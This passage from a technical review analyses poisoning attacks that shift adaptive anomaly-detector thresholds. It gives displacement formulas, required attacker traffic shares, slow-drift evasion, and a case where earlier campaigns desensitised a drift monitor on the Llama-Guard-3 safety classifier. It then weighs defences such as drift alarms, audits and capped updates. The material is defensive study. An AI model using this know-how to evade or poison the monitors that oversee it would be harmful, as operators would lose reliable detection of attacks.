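Their detector averages the last n inputs it accepted and flags a new input if its distance from that average (the centre) is more than a fixed radius. The radius never changes, but the centre moves, so an input that was once too far away can become acceptable. If attackers control all the traffic and place every input at the edge of the accepted region, the centre moves by

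D = i/n

radii after i inputs. With a window of 1,000, it takes 180 inputs to move the centre by 0.18 radii. A detector that never forgets an input is much harder to move, since D is then at most ln(1 + i/n). Moving its centre by five radii takes 147n inputs instead of 5n. But a detector with such a long memory also adjusts very slowly to benign shifts.

Attackers who control only a share ν of the traffic face a limit. Each of their inputs pushes the centre away by 1/n radii, and each benign input pulls it back by D/n on average. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν) × D, so the average displacement never exceeds

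D = ν / (1 − ν),

however long the attack lasts. At a share of 5% the limit is 0.053 radii, and at 10% it is 0.11.

Kloft and Laskov checked this on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the accepted region, so attackers would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation with the exploit predicted to need 15.2%, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Attackers would have to send 58,000 to 179,000 poisoned requests to a site with a million benign requests a day, but only 58 to 179 to a site with 1,000. A separate baseline for each account would be even easier to move, because the account's owner controls all of its traffic.

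The limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting benign inputs. As the centre moves, some benign inputs fall outside the radius and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore measure the FPR on held-out benign inputs. If it exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to a safe state and stops updating. The average displacement is then at most

D = (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With α at 0.5% and ν at 5%, this is 0.058 radii, barely more than before. In the tests, the detector's normal false positive rate was 0.1%, and a limit of 0.5% was high enough to avoid needless interruptions.

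An operator with a moving threshold would have to adapt this check, because raising a threshold lowers the held-out FPR, whereas moving the centre away from benign inputs raises it. In the rolling-quantile example, the held-out FPR would fall from 1% to zero, so the operator should freeze updates after a large change in either direction. This follows from the definitions, and Kloft and Laskov did not test it.

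The fixed radius also helps to limit the damage. Take a threshold set at the running mean plus k standard deviations, updated only with unflagged scores. Suppose attackers supply a share ν of those scores, all just below the threshold. If the benign scores have mean m and standard deviation σ, the threshold settles at about

m + kσ / √(1 − (k² + 1) × ν).

With m = 2, σ = 2 and k = 3, the threshold is 8 without attackers, 8.3 if they supply 1% of the scores and 10.5 if they supply 5%. At 10% the formula's denominator is zero, so the threshold rises without limit. Attackers cannot raise a rolling quantile this way if it leaves out flagged scores, because no score above the current threshold enters the window.

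### Autoencoders that resisted poisoning

Some detectors are harder for an attacker to shift than a simple average. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison autoencoders that monitor industrial plants and regularly retrain on readings that raised no alarm. The attacker, who knew everything about the detector and could falsify sensor readings, aimed to make it accept a later attack, such as a falsely low water-level reading that would make a tank overflow.

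Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten attacks recorded at a water treatment testbed. They could not hide any at full size, but four went undetected after being made smaller. One of these originally pushed a reading past its normal limits by 1.21 times its normal range, and they had to reduce this to 0.41 times. Another needed no poisoning, because at its reduced size the error was already below the threshold. Halving the threshold stopped that attack, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three.

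A plausible reason for this resistance is that the readings depend on each other. Attackers can push an average in any direction, but an autoencoder that learns to accept a false water level must still reproduce the flow into the tank. Poisoning was also difficult on artificial signals, where hiding a change of 0.4 in a wave that ran from −1 to 1 took more poisoned samples than there were training samples.

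These results show the limits of two search methods but do not prove that the detectors are secure. A follow-up paper, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020), reported that the same two kinds of attack were effective on both artificial and real industrial data. The first paper's results are therefore weak grounds for retraining a detector on unverified data.

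### Drift too slow to notice

A detector may also miss an attack that changes its inputs slowly enough. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied this with four simulated robots. A model predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and the prediction error was the anomaly score. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily growing error to the velocity readings.

The detectors almost never flagged drift slower than a certain rate, but almost always flagged drift slightly faster than that. This rate ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.012 per step across robots and detector settings, but hardly depended on the size of the prediction model. No detector flagged errors that swung back and forth around zero, even large ones. One robot was so unstable that a drift of 0.05 per step made it fall after about 25 steps, before any detector reacted.

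Hong's detectors compared each score with a fixed baseline, so fixed thresholds can have this weakness too. A moving baseline should make it worse. If an attacker who controls a whole stream, such as a hacked sensor, raises its scores by a steady amount ρ per input, a running mean with update rate λ lags behind them by only ρ/λ. In the earlier example, λ is 0.01, benign scores average 2 and the threshold starts at 8. A rise of 0.01 per input would bring the average score to 12 after 1,000 inputs. By then a fixed threshold would flag every input, while the moving threshold would flag about 2.1% of them, up from 1.8% before the drift began.

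### A separate alarm for drift

An operator can let the threshold follow traffic and run a separate test for whether the traffic has changed. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe one such test, the conformal martingale, as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that p-values will be low. After each input, the gambler's wealth M becomes

M_new = M_old × ε × p^(ε − 1),

where p is the input's conformal p-value and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how aggressive the bets are. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. If traffic has not changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler has no way to profit on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the wealth ever reaching L is at most 1/L. An alarm at L = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being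 false, however long the detector runs.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how fast the alarm would react. With 999 calibration scores, an attack that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 0.001. If such attacks make up 10% of traffic and ε is set to the best value for that share, the wealth reaches 100 after about 36 inputs. At a share of 1%, it takes about 2,700 inputs. At one in 10,000, it takes about 26 million inputs, or 26 days of traffic in the example service. Attacks that rare hardly move the threshold, though.

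The 1/L bound requires every p-value to be valid given the ones before it. A fixed calibration set does not ensure this, because the same sampling error affects every p-value, and even a small bias could cause a false alarm over a long stream. Long normal periods are also a problem, because repeated bets on a change usually lose when nothing has changed. With ε = 0.5, the wealth typically falls to a few billionths of its starting value after 100 normal inputs, and the bets would have to win back that loss during a later attack before they could raise an alarm. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software therefore includes a version that repeatedly restarts the bets.

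The alarm shows that traffic has changed but not why. Hennhöfer and colleagues deliberately keep the response separate from the alarm. If the system automatically recalibrated on recent traffic after each alarm, attackers could trigger the alarm and then supply the calibration data.

A sequential likelihood test is another option. The best-known version, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), keeps a running total like the ship detector's. Each observation adds

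log(chance of the observation after a change / chance before it)

to the total. Suppose 1% of inputs normally exceed a fixed reference score and the operator wants to notice a rise to 3%. Each input above the reference score adds 1.10 to the total, and each input below it subtracts 0.02. The total never falls below zero, so the test stays sensitive after a long normal period, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. It also needs stable scores before the change. On Hong's robots, whose prediction errors varied over time even without drift, CUSUM had an FPR of over 95%.

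If labels are available, a test can monitor errors directly. In the method of Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, the gambler bets that a threshold's error rate is above its limit:

M_new = M_old × (1 + λ × (z − limit)),

where z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. Timans and colleagues point out that adaptive conformal inference accumulates the same differences between errors and their target. It uses them to move the threshold, whereas their test uses them to raise an alarm.

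The betting test was tried on CIFAR-10 photos mixed with a growing share of house-number images, with total errors limited to 10%. A running average of the errors raised too many false alarms, while the betting test kept false alarms within its limit but took longer to react. As the share of house numbers grew, the betting test eventually rejected every threshold, a sign that the model needed updating. The guarantee covers each threshold separately, so it does not cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold still looks acceptable.

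### Alarms on systems that keep changing

Repeated recalibration increases the chance of using a bad threshold at some point. If each new threshold has a 5% chance of being badly set, an operator who recalibrates 100 times has a 99.4% chance of using at least one bad threshold. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) divide one error budget among all the recalibrations. They also run a single betting test across all of them without resetting it, so evidence from before a threshold change still counts.

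Their system answers questions with a set of candidate answers, and an error is a set that omits the correct one. Whenever the operator changes the model or the threshold, the system calibrates on labelled questions drawn after that choice. In replays of recorded scores with a total false-alarm budget of 5%, the alarm sounded within 5,000 questions in all 210 cases where the change was harmful, and never sounded in the 222 cases with a harmless change or none. When a worse model replaced a better one, the error rate was 9.9% with new labels, just under the 10% target, but reached 16.4% when the old model's scores were reused.

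The alarm tolerates some deterioration because it compares errors with a guaranteed upper limit rather than with the target. With 100 calibration questions and a target of 10%, that limit was 17.5%. The experiments included no attackers. The method also needs the correct answer to every question it bets on.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, come closer to addressing attacks on a detector. They monitored Llama-Guard-3, a classifier that judges whether a chatbot exchange is safe. They used a probe to estimate, from the classifier's internal values, how likely each verdict was to be right. They then used CUSUM tests to detect a rise in doubtful verdicts, with separate tests for exchanges judged safe and those judged unsafe. A monitor that only counted blocked exchanges would miss harmful ones that the classifier accepts.

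Each simulated campaign used one category of harm that was missing from the probe's training data. After 2,000 normal exchanges, the campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. The alarm sounded in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, after about 420 campaign exchanges. It also sounded in 14 of 90 runs without a campaign. A simpler monitor that tracked the classifier's scores detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4%, and had no false alarms in the 90 normal runs.

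An alarm that reacts at 11.5% could come too late for some kinds of poisoning. Kloft and Laskov's easiest exploit needed only 5.5% of traffic, although the two systems are too different to compare directly.

After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled a sample of exchanges and retrained the probe. They accepted the new probe only if, on separate labelled exchanges, it caught nearly as much harm as before the campaign and blocked few additional harmless exchanges. Retraining succeeded in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels and at most 1,500. The median improvement in the share of harm caught was only 1.4 percentage points, so the procedure mainly kept the system from getting worse.

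After a successful repair, the monitor treated the campaign's exchanges as normal traffic. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of campaigns to see how this affected later alarms. In two of them, a later campaign raised no alarm because the earlier ones had made doubtful verdicts common. In the longest sequence, more than half of the traffic the monitor treated as normal came from earlier campaigns. The drift alarm had therefore become less sensitive by adapting, as a threshold can. These campaigns followed a fixed schedule, and nobody tried to evade the monitor.

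### What each safeguard costs and stops

The safeguard that takes the least computation is to exclude suspicious inputs when updating the threshold. *TrackShield* (2026) describes a defence against attacks meant to overload systems that track many moving objects. It updates its estimate of a normal workload only from video frames that score below its anomaly threshold and do not reach its limits on admitted objects. According to the paper, this limits contamination by obvious attacks. Inputs just below the threshold can still contaminate the estimate. TrackShield also measures normal variation by the median absolute deviation, which is much less affected by a few extreme values than the standard deviation is.

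Letting the detector's verdicts decide how each score counts is riskier. *CP-uniGuard* (2025), which defends groups of machines that share what they perceive against malicious members, keeps separate windows of scores it judged benign and scores it judged contaminated. It moves the threshold towards the midpoint between a high benign score and a low contaminated one. If those scores are 0.3 and 0.7, the midpoint is 0.5. If wrongly accepted attacks raised the benign score to 0.48, the midpoint would rise to 0.59, and the detector could then accept attacks with higher scores.

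Updates that use only verified benign inputs avoid this feedback. *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (2026), which concerns industrial networks, raises a threshold only after testing it on traffic known to be benign. Attackers cannot influence such an update unless they corrupt the verification. However, according to the paper, a higher threshold may also suppress correct alerts.

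A random audit can show whether a rise in scores comes from benign users or attackers. If attacks make up 10% of traffic, a sample of 300 inputs will contain about 30 attacks, and one person can label the sample in two and a half hours at 30 seconds per input. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the sample will usually contain none. A more efficient audit would sample the inputs that score between the old and proposed thresholds, because the change would let those through. In the rolling quantile example, most of them would be attacks.

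Capping how far each update can move the threshold adds almost no computation, but it only delays a patient attacker. A fixed maximum for the threshold limits the total damage. The operator could set this maximum to the highest value that still catches an acceptable share of known attacks. If a benign shift in the inputs pushed scores past the maximum, false alarms would increase until someone intervened.

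| Safeguard | Main cost | What it stops | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out flagged inputs | Threshold may freeze after a benign shift | Obvious attacks, but not those just below the threshold | Tested by Kravchik and Shabtai as part of retraining, with mixed later results |
| Freezing updates when the held-out FPR changes | A trusted, up-to-date benign set | Large displacement by attackers with a small share of traffic | Tested by Kloft and Laskov for a moving centre; inference for a moving threshold |
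| Updating only from verified benign inputs | Labels or a trusted source | Poisoning, if the verification is sound | Tested for benign shift; inference for attackers |
| Drift alarm | False alarms and staff to respond | Large campaigns, but not slow or rare attacks | Tested by Sandoval and Topcu on simulated campaigns |
| Random audit | Hundreds of labels per alarm | Mistaking a large campaign for a benign shift | Labelled audits tested by Sandoval and Topcu; sampling between thresholds is inference |
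| Cap on each update | Slower response to benign shifts | Sudden jumps | Inference |
| Fixed outer limit | More false alarms after a large benign shift | An unlimited rise | Inference |

Some of these safeguards would work better together. Suppose the threshold can rise by at most 5% every half hour. In the example with 10% attacks, a conformal martingale would raise the alarm within seconds, and one person could label 300 inputs before the threshold rose by more than 28%. But even that rise could let through attacks that score only slightly above the threshold.
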